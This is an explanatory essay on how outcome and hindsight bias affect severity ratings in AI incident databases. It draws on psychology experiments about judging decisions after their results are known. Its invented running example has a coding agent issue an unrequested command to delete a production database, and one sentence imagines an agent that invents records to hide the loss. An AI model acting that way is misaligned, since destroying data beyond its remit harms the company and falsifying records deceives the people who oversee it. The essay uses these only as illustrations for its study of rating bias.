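# Outcome and Hindsight Bias in Rating the Severity of AI Incidents

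## What does a severity rating of an AI event measure?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or something, or nearly does. For example, a self-driving car might hit a pedestrian, a chatbot might give a user bad medical advice, or a software agent might delete files without being asked. Researchers, volunteers and international bodies collect these events in public databases. Many of these databases give each event a severity rating, which is a score on an ordered scale for how serious the event was or could have been. The person or language model that assigns the rating is called the coder.

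Coders usually know how an event ended before they rate it, and often they know how much press it got. This knowledge can lead to two errors. Outcome bias is judging a decision or action by its result rather than by what could have been known at the time. Hindsight bias is overestimating how likely or foreseeable an outcome was after learning that it happened. Whether either bias can distort a severity rating depends on what the rating measures, and the main schemes for AI incidents measure different things.

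### Who rates AI incidents, and from what

Most severity ratings are based on journalism. Anyone can submit a report to the public AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident record. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe the contents as publicly documented allegations, which the database "does not independently adjudicate". They tell editors to state the harm in the incident's title and to name in the description who or what the event harmed, so a coder who opens a record learns the outcome from its first line.

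Press coverage affects which events coders see. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, found that English-language articles made up more than 99 percent of the database's reports. They expected newsworthy harms to be overrepresented and events before deployment to be underrepresented, and they noted that reports often lack technical detail about the system. Without that detail, it is harder to judge what might have happened. A newspaper can report that a company lost its data, but it will less often explain which permissions the system held or whether anyone had tested the backups.

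Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did the early coding by hand. Two annotators classified each incident independently before peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. Coding by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the database had been classified under CSET's newer taxonomy.

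Language models now do most of the rating. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, a research project that builds on the same database, covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. In the method described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), one call to a language model summarises the reports and lists the harms they mention under set categories. A separate call then rates the severity of those harms from the list alone, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassifications. This keeps the journalist's tone out of the rating, but the rating still depends on the outcome because the list records the harms that were reported.

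The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that rates the severity of AI events from news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its software takes in news events one to four days after they occur. A language model then generates the severity label from the three articles whose outlets rank highest. The OECD chose the four-day window to catch the peak of media coverage, so the model assigns the label when the outcome may still be unsettled.

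### Three things a rating can measure

An invented example will help to keep matters apart. A company lets a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software commands on its own, work on its systems. The agent sends a command to delete the production database, the live store of the company's customer records. The event can end in three ways:

- (a) an engineer sees the command in time and cancels it;
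- (b) the command runs, but the company restores the data from backups;
- (c) the command runs and the data are lost for good.

The engineer and the backups are barriers, which are anything that can stop an event from causing harm. Ending (a) is a near miss, an event that could easily have caused harm but did not because of luck or a late intervention.

A coder might rate realized harm, meaning the harm that actually occurred. This rating should differ across the endings. On a scale from 1 to 5, a coder might give the cancelled command a 1, the afternoon of restoring backups a 2 and the permanent loss a 4.

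A coder might instead rate potential harm, meaning the harm the event could credibly have caused if nobody had stopped it or luck had been worse. If the coder rates the event as it stood when the agent sent the command, this rating should be the same for all three endings, because the agent's permissions, the data at stake, and the barriers in its way were the same in each.

The coder might instead rate how badly the system behaved, by asking whether the company had forbidden changes to live data and whether the agent checked what it was about to delete or asked for approval. These answers, too, are the same however the event ended. But bad conduct differs from potential harm. An agent that deletes a worthless scratch copy against a direct order behaves badly, though little is at stake. An agent may also behave reasonably and put a whole business at risk, if it carries out an engineer's careless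 instruction.

### What the main schemes record

CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, mixed realized and potential harm on one scale. The definition of its field "Overall severity of harm" begins with an estimate of the harm caused, but the levels also cover harm that "nearly occurred". For example, an event counts as "severe" if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A death and a narrow escape could therefore receive the same level. Coders used a second field, "Harm nearly missed?", to tell them apart. Of the 100 incidents coded under this edition, they marked 41 as "harm caused" and 15 as "near miss". Working mainly from press reports, they marked the other 44 as "unclear/unknown" because they could not settle whether harm had occurred.

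Hoffmann and Frase's framework, published two years later, more firmly separates a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which harm did not occur but reasonably could have. It treats near misses as the most imminent kind of harm issue. In their example, a self-driving car fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. This is a harm event if the car injures a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps aside at the last second, and a harm issue without imminent danger if the crossing is empty.

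The injury and the near miss differ only in the pedestrian's reflexes, so a rating of potential harm should treat them alike. In the third case, the crossing was already empty when the car ran the light, so rating its potential harm lower would not be biased.

The 2023 framework has no severity scale; Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work. When they applied the framework to the database, they also did not separate events from issues for intangible harms, such as those from misinformation or hate speech, because the line is blurred and the reports rarely give enough detail. A chatbot's offensive answer therefore falls into the same category whether or not it harmed anyone.

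The OECD sorts events by whether harm occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm such as injury, violated rights or damage to property, and an AI hazard as one that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses count as hazards. Each class has a graver tier, "serious AI incident" and "serious AI hazard", so the scheme does grade the potential harm of hazards. It works poorly for events that caused a little harm and nearly caused a great deal. The OECD's monitor gives every event one label, and an event like ending (b) would most naturally be labelled an incident with minor harm, while the cancelled command in ending (a), which caused no harm, could qualify as a serious hazard.

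The MIT tracker has the most explicit scale, and it measures realized harm. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page scored ten types of harm, adapted from CSET, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Five are material (bodily harm, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment). The other five are toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to people's rights, to their privacy or to democratic norms. The current version keeps the five levels but lists thirteen types, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the rating as "how serious the harm was", in the past tense.

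On the current page, "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question, so the bottom of the scale combines trivial harms, absent harms and averted disasters. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a June 2026 export of the tracker with 1,498 incidents, of which 1,166 had a 1 for direct financial harm. The score doesn't show how many of those 1,166 came close to a 5. The export also has separate ratings for indirect harm and for harm "inferred" from the incident information, but Giudici and colleagues don't make clear whether inferred harm can include harm that somebody prevented.

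Applied to the invented example, on a plain reading of the definitions and on the assumption that the loss of the database would materially damage the company, the schemes give these results:

| Ending | CSET 2021, severity | CSET 2021, "Harm nearly missed?" | CSET 2023 | OECD monitor | MIT tracker, financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) engineer cancels | Moderate | Near miss | Near miss | Hazard | Negligible |
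| (b) backups restore the data | Moderate | Harm caused | Harm event | Incident | Negligible or slightly higher |
| (c) data lost | Moderate | Harm caused | Harm event | Incident | Higher, by size of loss |

The cells for ending (a) are based on the assumption that the engineer's intervention was lucky or unusual. If a person routinely approves every such command, the near-miss label is doubtful. The AI Incident Database, for example, does not normally count an event as near harm when a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

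None of these schemes grades the system's conduct. CSET's first taxonomy comes closest. In its field for probable intent, coders marked 72 of 100 incidents as accidents, and in its field for causative factors, they chose among failures of specification, robustness and assurance. These fields record the kind of failure but not how bad it was. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gathered 88 criteria from existing frameworks and sorted them into eight groups. It placed 17 of them, including severity, under "harm details", and none of the groups covered how well or badly the system had acted. A low severity score therefore doesn't mean that the system behaved acceptably, because no coder rated its conduct.

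### Expected severity, and where the two biases enter

Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. The usual way to turn this into a number for a single event is expected severity. A coder lists the ways in which the event could have ended, multiplies the severity of each by its probability, and adds up the products:

E = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

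Here s₁ is the severity of one possible ending, p₁ is its probability, judged from what one could know at the chosen moment, and the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that when the agent sent its command, the chance of a cancellation was 0.6, of a successful restoration 0.3 and of permanent loss 0.1. With the severities from before, expected severity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, whichever ending occurs.

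The arithmetic treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which ordered labels do not justify, as Giudici and colleagues point out about the MIT scores. The choice of scale can greatly change the result. On the 1-to-5 scale, permanent loss contributes 0.4 of the 1.6 total, or a quarter. If the three endings instead cost nothing, 20,000 dollars and 5 million dollars, the expected cost is 506,000 dollars, and permanent loss accounts for about 99 percent of it. Where a coder can estimate money, hours or injuries, those estimates suit the formula better than labels do.

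Expected severity is also only one reading of potential harm. Phrases such as "nearly occurred" and "could plausibly lead to" refer to a bad outcome that could have happened, without weighting it by its probability. A coder who follows them would rate the permanent loss itself and answer 4, while the formula gives 1.6. Two unbiased coders can therefore disagree by more than two points just because they read potential harm differently.

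Hindsight bias changes the probabilities a coder assigns to the possible outcomes. After a permanent loss, a coder may feel that it was coming all along and put its chance at 0.5, with 0.3 for restoration and 0.2 for cancellation, which raises expected severity from 1.6 to 2.8. After a cancellation, the same coder may think the engineer was bound to notice and put the chance of cancellation at 0.9, with 0.08 for restoration and 0.02 for permanent loss, which lowers expected severity to 1.14.

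Outcome bias can occur even when coders judge probabilities correctly. A coder can accept that the chance of permanent data loss was 0.1 in every case and still judge the agent's conduct as worse in cases where the data were permanently lost. Giving coders agreed probabilities would therefore greatly reduce hindsight bias, but would not by itself remove outcome bias.

Realized harm depends on the outcome, so a coder rating it should take the outcome into account. For ratings of potential harm and conduct, knowing the outcome can cause bias, but it can also be legitimate evidence of facts that were already true at the time of the command. If the company restores its data, the coder learns that the backups worked and may reasonably lower the estimated chance of permanent loss. If an engineer notices the command and cancels it, the coder learns much less, since one such case is weak evidence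 of how often somebody would have been watching. The outcome is also less informative when the record already covers the same facts. If the record states that the company had tested its backups the day before, the successful restoration adds almost nothing.

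## Does knowing the outcome change how people judge the same conduct?

To test for either bias, an experimenter has to keep the facts of a case fixed and change only its ending. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s, mostly with medical decisions, gambles and historical events. Their subjects judged physicians and generals rather than software agents, but the task resembles that of a coder rating an AI incident. The subjects read a short account that included the ending, then judged how good the decision was or how likely the ending had been.

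### The same decision with a good or a bad result

Outcomes can be legitimate evidence in medicine too. If a patient dies, a judge can reasonably suspect that the surgeon ignored warning signs. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tried to rule out this inference by giving subjects the probabilities of the possible outcomes and telling them that the decision maker had no other relevant information. Under those conditions, the outcome is no longer evidence about the decision, so any effect it has on the rating is outcome bias.

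In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

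Each student saw both versions, far apart in the questionnaire. They gave both versions the same rating in 46 percent of the matched pairs, rated the success higher in 44 percent, and rated the failure higher in 9 percent. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

Four more experiments varied the materials and closed loopholes:

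| Experiment | Subjects | What they judged | Scale | Average advantage of the better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 3.50 to 4.97, by type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.91 |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions, and the physicians' competence | −30 to 30; 0 to 100 | 2.90; 3.41 |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | Yes or no at eight prices | More willing after wins, less after losses |

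The gambles in the third experiment gave subjects the least room to imagine hidden facts, because Baron and Hershey told them to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the result. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. Subjects rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated his decision to take the sure $200 more highly if they read that the gamble would have lost.

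The fifth experiment tested whether subjects would follow the outcome when they had a good reason to judge the other way. Subjects imagined that another student twice chose a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them 20 dollars. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. Some subjects read that the student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary deck. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to leave, so a student who switched after losing had reasoned better than one who switched after winning. Subjects' willingness to let the student choose for them followed the result instead. After two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

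Baron and Hershey asked eight people in their first experiment whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no but still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, yet each had favoured successes, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey left out the ratings of anyone who thought the outcome should count, and a small gap between ratings of successes and failures remained.

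The first experiment's 20 students were too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated it with 692 people recruited online, using preregistered hypotheses and analyses. They used only the heart operation case, and each participant saw only one outcome, as a coder normally would. On the original scale, the decision's average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

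Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For a physician's decision, d was 1.10, compared with 0.53 in the original study. For a patient's own decision, it was 0.77, compared with 0.21. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers closely, because d is calculated differently for the two designs and the single scenario may happen to produce a strong effect. Participants who see only one ending also have no earlier answer to repeat.

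In the replication, unlike in the original, participants in every condition averaged above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes) when asked whether they should take the outcome into account. Some of that may be self-justification, since they answered after giving their ratings. But the answers suggest that much of the 1.11-point gap came from people who thought they should consider the outcome. The only 44 participants who thought they should not also rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96, though with so few people the estimate of d ranges from 0.21 to 1.08.

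If a coding manual doesn't specify whether the result counts towards how "serious" an agent's behaviour was, coders are as free to include it as these participants were. A definition would remove that part of the problem, but the 44 suggest that some of the effect would remain. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that read about the decision without an ending, so their data do not show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

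### The same facts with a different ending

In experiments on hindsight bias, people judge how likely an outcome was rather than how good a decision was. The classic ones are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and four possible outcomes. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that reported a different outcome to each group as the true one, so the sentence was false for three of them.

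Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent, although the instructions asked them to judge in the light of the passage. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students who read that the Gurkhas had won, and estimates for both kinds of stalemate also rose when students read that they had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and students rated the reported outcome as more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only about 2 percent of students gave the reported outcome a 100 percent chance.

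In a second experiment, he told students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The average gain was still 9.2 points. In a third, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. The probabilities they guessed were 8.7 points higher than a comparison group's. Neither figure was significantly lower than the 10.8 points in the first experiment.

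Attempts to replicate these experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public catalogue of replications, lists three attempts, two of them as failures, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The successful attempt, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants. Hindsight bias has also been studied with other designs, and a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault and colleagues found a modest average effect (d = 0.39).

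The wording of the question also seems to matter more than Fischhoff's second experiment suggests. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged the probability of the actual outcome in hindsight, giving an average of 58.85 percent. When the experimenters then asked the same people to judge it in foresight, the average fell to 49.22 percent, even though they still knew what had happened. People can apparently set aside an outcome to some extent when the question clearly asks them to, and part of the measured bias may come from participants answering a different question from the one the experimenter intended.

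### How a finished story could shift a coder's rating

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three components: distorted memory of one's own earlier judgment, a changed belief about how likely the event objectively was, and a changed belief about one's own ability to predict it. They trace these to selective recall, the effort to make sense of what happened, the ease of understanding a known outcome, and motives such as the wish for closure. These causes would not all affect a coder equally.

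Hindsight bias can distort people's memory of their earlier judgments. Fischhoff describes a study in which, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated how likely various results were. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred. An editor who follows an AI incident from the first report to the last could make the same mistake, and might wrongly recall having expected the backups to fail. A coder who reads a completed record once has no earlier estimate to misremember, so this memory effect should matter mainly when someone re-rates an old incident or updates a record.

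Sense-making should affect nearly every coder, because it changes which facts look important. Fischhoff's passage on the war said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who weren't told the outcome rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 for those told that the British won and 4.11 for those told that the Gurkhas won. In the earlier example of the coding agent and the production database, a coder who knows the data are gone for good may see the agent's broad permissions as the cause of a disaster that was bound to happen. If an engineer cancelled the command, the same permissions may seem a background detail, and the engineer's vigilance may seem the important fact.

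Hindsight has already shaped a news story before the coder reads it, because the journalist knows the ending and selects the details that explain it. This makes the story easy to follow, and readers may mistake that ease for evidence that the event was likely all along. If so, a clear account of an accident would mislead readers about its probability more than a confused one, though none of the experiments here tested that on incident reports.

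Baron and Hershey proposed a related mechanism for outcome bias, in which the result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death on the operating table brings to mind the risk of death, which was an equally good argument against operating before anyone knew the result. They tested this by having subjects rate the importance of the arguments on each side. In the second experiment, subjects rated favourable arguments as more important after good outcomes when physicians decided on surgery, but not when patients did or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference and concluded that attention accounts for at most part of the bias. Pezzo (2018) tested three possible intermediate causes of outcome bias and found that none accounted for most of it.

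The components of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. In an experiment reported in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted toward the outcome, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it than before. A coder who is surprised to learn that an agent deleted a database and then invented records to hide the loss may likewise conclude that nobody could have foreseen it. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that hindsight always inflates severity ratings and correct them all by a fixed amount.

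### Experts and professional coaches

Students and online volunteers might be easier to sway than specialists. Since 1985, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' closed-claims project has collected finished malpractice claims and had independent reviewers judge the care, in order to learn what causes injuries and how to prevent them. The investigators worried that relying on reviewers could introduce a bias, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. These reviewers work much like AI incident coders, who also read someone else's summary of an event that has already ended.

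Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether an injury's severity affects how physicians judge the care, using 112 practising anesthesiologists and 21 cases. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except for the injury, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one or a permanent injury with a plausible temporary one. They then randomly divided the original and altered versions between two sets. The share of reviewers who judged the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary.

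The outcome influenced these reviewers despite their years of training, and the shift is large enough to change a verdict from acceptable to unacceptable. Expert judgment does not always shift this much. When community physicians said whether the patient in a malpractice case should have been referred to a specialist, changing the patient's outcome barely affected their answers, while changing how the patient had first presented affected them substantially. One possible reason is that knowing the outcome affects answers to a yes-or-no question about a particular action less than it affects a general verdict on the quality of care. If so, the outcome should influence a coder asked whether an agent had permission to delete live data less than one asked how badly the agent behaved.

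Professional sport offers evidence from people who suffer the consequences of their own errors. A basketball team that wins by one point has played about as well as one that loses by one point, so the coach has almost the same reason to change the line-up either way. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) found that professional football coaches revised their strategy more after losses than after wins, even when the loss was narrow. The published version, which has the same title, reports the same pattern for professional basketball coaches, including after expected losses and losses due to factors beyond the team's control.

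The data covered more than 20,000 National Basketball Association games. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, one of the economists put the increase in starting line-up changes after narrow losses, compared with narrow wins, at 17 percent. BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again* reports that their model implies the hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season. *Replication*, by Meier, Flepp and Franck, later confirmed that coaches in the league change their line-ups more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins.

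Coaches show the effect despite their experience and the high stakes, but their behaviour is only indirect evidence about judgment. A coach may know that a one-point loss means little and still change the line-up because the owner and the fans expect a response. Incident coders rarely face that pressure. They also lack the feedback coaches get from playing another game every few days, which can show that the last change was a mistake.

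### When the outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey did not claim that judging by results is always wrong. If a judge knows little except that a space shuttle exploded, it is reasonable to suspect bad decisions, and more so when the people involved have a motive to hide what they knew. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, used this point to criticise the research field. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, summarises their objection as being that studies of judging by results had failed to establish that it was a bias.

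Lipshitz replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic form of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Bad decisions tend to have bad outcomes, but it does not follow that a bad outcome came from a bad decision. A bad outcome is still evidence against a decision to the extent that bad decisions produce such outcomes more often than good ones do. When an agent loses data, the strength of that evidence depends on how often a well-configured agent would have lost the data too. Courts face the same issue. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that outcome information can have real value as proof, although judges and scholars have mostly tried to keep it from influencing juries.

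The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a more radical defense of hindsight bias in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019). In his definition, a judge assesses how strongly the evidence available to some person supported a hypothesis, H. The judge shows hindsight bias if learning that H is true raises the judge's estimate of that support. Hedden argues, for two reasons, that a rational judge should often respond this way.

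One reason knowing the outcome can matter is that it hints at evidence the people judging never saw. In one experiment, mock jurors judged a railway company after a derailment. A long-serving railway employee has seen things that no briefing document can convey. Evidence generally points toward truths more often than falsehoods, so the derailment is a sign that the employee's full evidence pointed toward danger more strongly than the briefing did.

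The other reason applies even when the judge has all the evidence the person had, because it can be hard to tell what a body of evidence supports. Hedden imagines someone who is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten part of a formula. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 99.9 percent chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1 percent. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is probably right, and the data probably supported the high estimate all along.

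Hedden supports this with an argument from symmetry. Most philosophers accept that if a reliable expert says your evidence strongly supports H, you should become more confident in H. But if one proposition raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first. So learning that H is true should make you more confident that the evidence favoured H. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an online essay, similarly argues that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure how confident they were should raise their estimate of that confidence once the event has happened. A commenter objected that later observations cannot change a probability assigned in the past. That is true, but they can change a person's estimate of it.

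Hedden grants that people who learn an outcome may shift their judgments too far, or for irrelevant reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. But he warns that shielding jurors from outcomes may make their judgments less accurate. Gerken, in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), replies that empirical researchers often already recognise the principles behind Hedden's argument and use them in their explanations. For example, Baron and Hershey tried to remove hidden information. Hedden's defence is therefore stronger against some experiments than others.

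Hedden's explanation fails for the gambles, because a fair roulette wheel with stated odds leaves no hidden evidence for the outcome to reveal. If subjects had been making reasonable guesses about hidden facts, the effect should have been larger in the medical cases, where such facts are easy to imagine. Instead, it was about twice as large in the gambles on the same 60-point scale. The materials differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive evidence against the explanation. The card decks are even harder to explain as inference, because there the outcome did carry information, and subjects' ratings moved in the opposite direction from the one it supported.

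The defence also applies less here because it concerns probabilities. It gives no reason to judge conduct more harshly once the facts and probabilities are settled, and Baron and Hershey measured judgments made under those conditions.

In the medical vignettes, some of the outcome's effect on ratings may come from reasonable inference. The heart-surgery scenario gives the average death rate for the operation but not how this patient's risk compared with it. A participant who reads that the patient died might infer that he was frailer than most and that the physician should have noticed. Baron and Hershey told subjects that there was nothing more to know, but concede that some may not have believed it. Some of the large gap that Aiyer and colleagues found could reflect such inferences. Caplan and colleagues' reviewers could likewise have inferred from a permanent injury that the lapse was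 longer than the summary described. Their experiment shows that severity moves expert ratings by around 30 points, but not how much of that shift was error.

Fischhoff himself allowed that some of the change in his first experiment could be learning. His third experiment permits a stricter check, because the students had to guess a quantity that he had measured, namely the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. Most of his endings were false, but for each event one group did read the true one. Their average guesses about the probability of that true outcome compare as follows, in percent:

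| Event | Actual answer of students without the outcome | Guess by students without the outcome | Guess by students with the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British–Gurkha war | 29.4 | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| Near-riot in Atlanta | 11.3 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| First therapy patient | 34.4 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| Second therapy patient | 26.9 | 22.4 | 36.6 |

For all four events, the students who knew the true outcome were further off in guessing how other readers had understood the passage, and their guesses were always too high. If knowing the outcome had helped them see what the passage supported, their guesses should on average have been more accurate. Four events and groups of about 20 students are too few to refute Hedden, who claims only that some upward shift is often rational, but the results suggest that people shift more than the evidence warrants.

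The basketball result is also hard to explain as learning, because a coach who knows the game was decided by one point learns almost nothing more from whether the team won or lost.

Incident coders usually work in conditions more like Caplan's than the roulette wheel. Press reports often leave out technical facts, and a permanent loss is some evidence about them. Hedden's argument is therefore strongest for the sparse records common in AI incident databases. But when a coder rates such an event higher after a loss, it is impossible to tell from the rating alone how much of the increase came from a reasonable inference about the missing facts and how much from bias. Separating the two requires either a fuller record or a second rating by someone who has read the same facts without the outcome.

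## What does a near miss show about risk, and how do people read it?

The experiments described so far mostly compare a good outcome with a bad one. A near miss is harder to classify because nobody was harmed, but there is still reason for alarm. *Close encounters*, Dillon's summary of research on how people respond to near misses, limits the term to cases in which a person has a real expectation of disaster but escapes it by chance. For example, a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, or a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide. People can read either event as evidence that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. A coder who rates potential harm faces the same choice, and people tend to feel reassured unless something in the story prevents it.

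### Rating a manager who escaped failure by luck

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because they treat near misses as successes. To test this, they described a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failed mission, and asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager.

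Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and after a success. Ratings after a failure differed significantly from both, so participants held the manager accountable only when luck did not prevent a failure.

The near miss and the failure differ only by chance, so there is no reason to rate the manager's decisions differently in those two cases. The near miss could reasonably be rated below the success, because a narrow escape exposes a flaw that a smooth mission may hide. Participants largely did the opposite, rating the near-miss manager above the failed one and not clearly below the successful one. Like Aiyer and colleagues' replication, however, the study had no version in which participants rated the manager without knowing the outcome, so it cannot show whether they were too harsh on the failed manager or too kind to the lucky one.

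Raters who worked at NASA still showed this pattern, as did the experienced anesthesiologists in Caplan and colleagues' experiment. Dillon and Tinsley regard the lenient ratings as a missed chance for both the manager and the organisation to learn.

### Felt risk and calculated risk

Dillon and Tinsley's next studies tested whether information about near misses changes what people do afterwards. In one comparison, shown in the paper's online supplement, participants read failure data, and the group without near-miss information read the text without its last paragraph. The supplement also includes estimates of wheel damage, a description of the payoffs for students, and a screen on which participants entered daily operations.

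People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley examined whether this was Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability in proportion to the strength of new evidence. If earlier missions took the same gamble and survived, the gamble may be safer than it looked. They concluded that people perceived less risk without necessarily judging failure less likely.

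Dillon and Tinsley separate two kinds of risk. Calculated risk is the probability that a person works out from figures by following rules. For example, two failures in 50 attempts suggest a 4 percent chance of failure. Felt risk is how dangerous the situation seems. They speculate that it comes from the associations the situation calls to mind.

A person's estimate of a risk can differ from how dangerous it feels. Two engineers might both put the chance of a coding agent's deletion command getting past the company's checks at 10 percent. One of them remembers three earlier scares that came to nothing, feels at ease, and gives the agent wider permissions. Asking the engineers for a probability would not reveal this difference. An incident coding form with fields for probability and severity could have the same weakness if coders base the probability on the facts and the severity label on their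 sense of danger. Dillon and Tinsley studied choices rather than severity labels, so applying their findings to labels is conjecture.

Later work examined how a near miss leads to a riskier choice. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told participants about a hurricane threat. Some also learned of an earlier harmless near miss, some of a near miss with salient negative details, and some of neither. Those who learned of the harmless near miss were less likely to take protective measures than either of the other groups.

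The participants' general willingness to take risks was the same across groups, but their optimism varied with the kind of near miss they read about. Optimism statistically accounted for part of the link between what they read and what they decided. This does not prove that optimism caused the decision, because a third factor, such as relief, could have both raised optimism and reduced precautions.

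In *Close encounters*, Dillon attributes the effect to a change in how people perceive the danger or its consequences, rather than its likelihood. In the formula for expected severity, a near miss would then lower a coder's estimate of how bad the worst outcome would be, but not of its probability. Giving coders agreed probabilities would do little to correct this.

### Disasters that did not occur and disasters that almost happened

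Most of this research used hurricanes, which threaten the same places repeatedly and often miss. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) proposed in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier near misses lowers people's perception of the risk more than it should. They studied decisions about whether to buy flood insurance and whether to evacuate. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both professional risk experts and members of the public showed the effect.

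Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss on later decisions depends on how people interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more willing to take precautions. The experiments covered hurricane evacuation, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling, and the participants differed in how much they knew about such hazards.

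Dillon calls the reassuring version a resilient near miss, because the system seems to have withstood the threat, and the alarming version a vulnerable near miss. A small change in the story can turn one into the other. For example, one report might describe a storm that left a house undamaged, and a second might include the same facts plus a falling tree that crushed the car next door. The house is undamaged in both, but the added detail makes the danger easy to picture.

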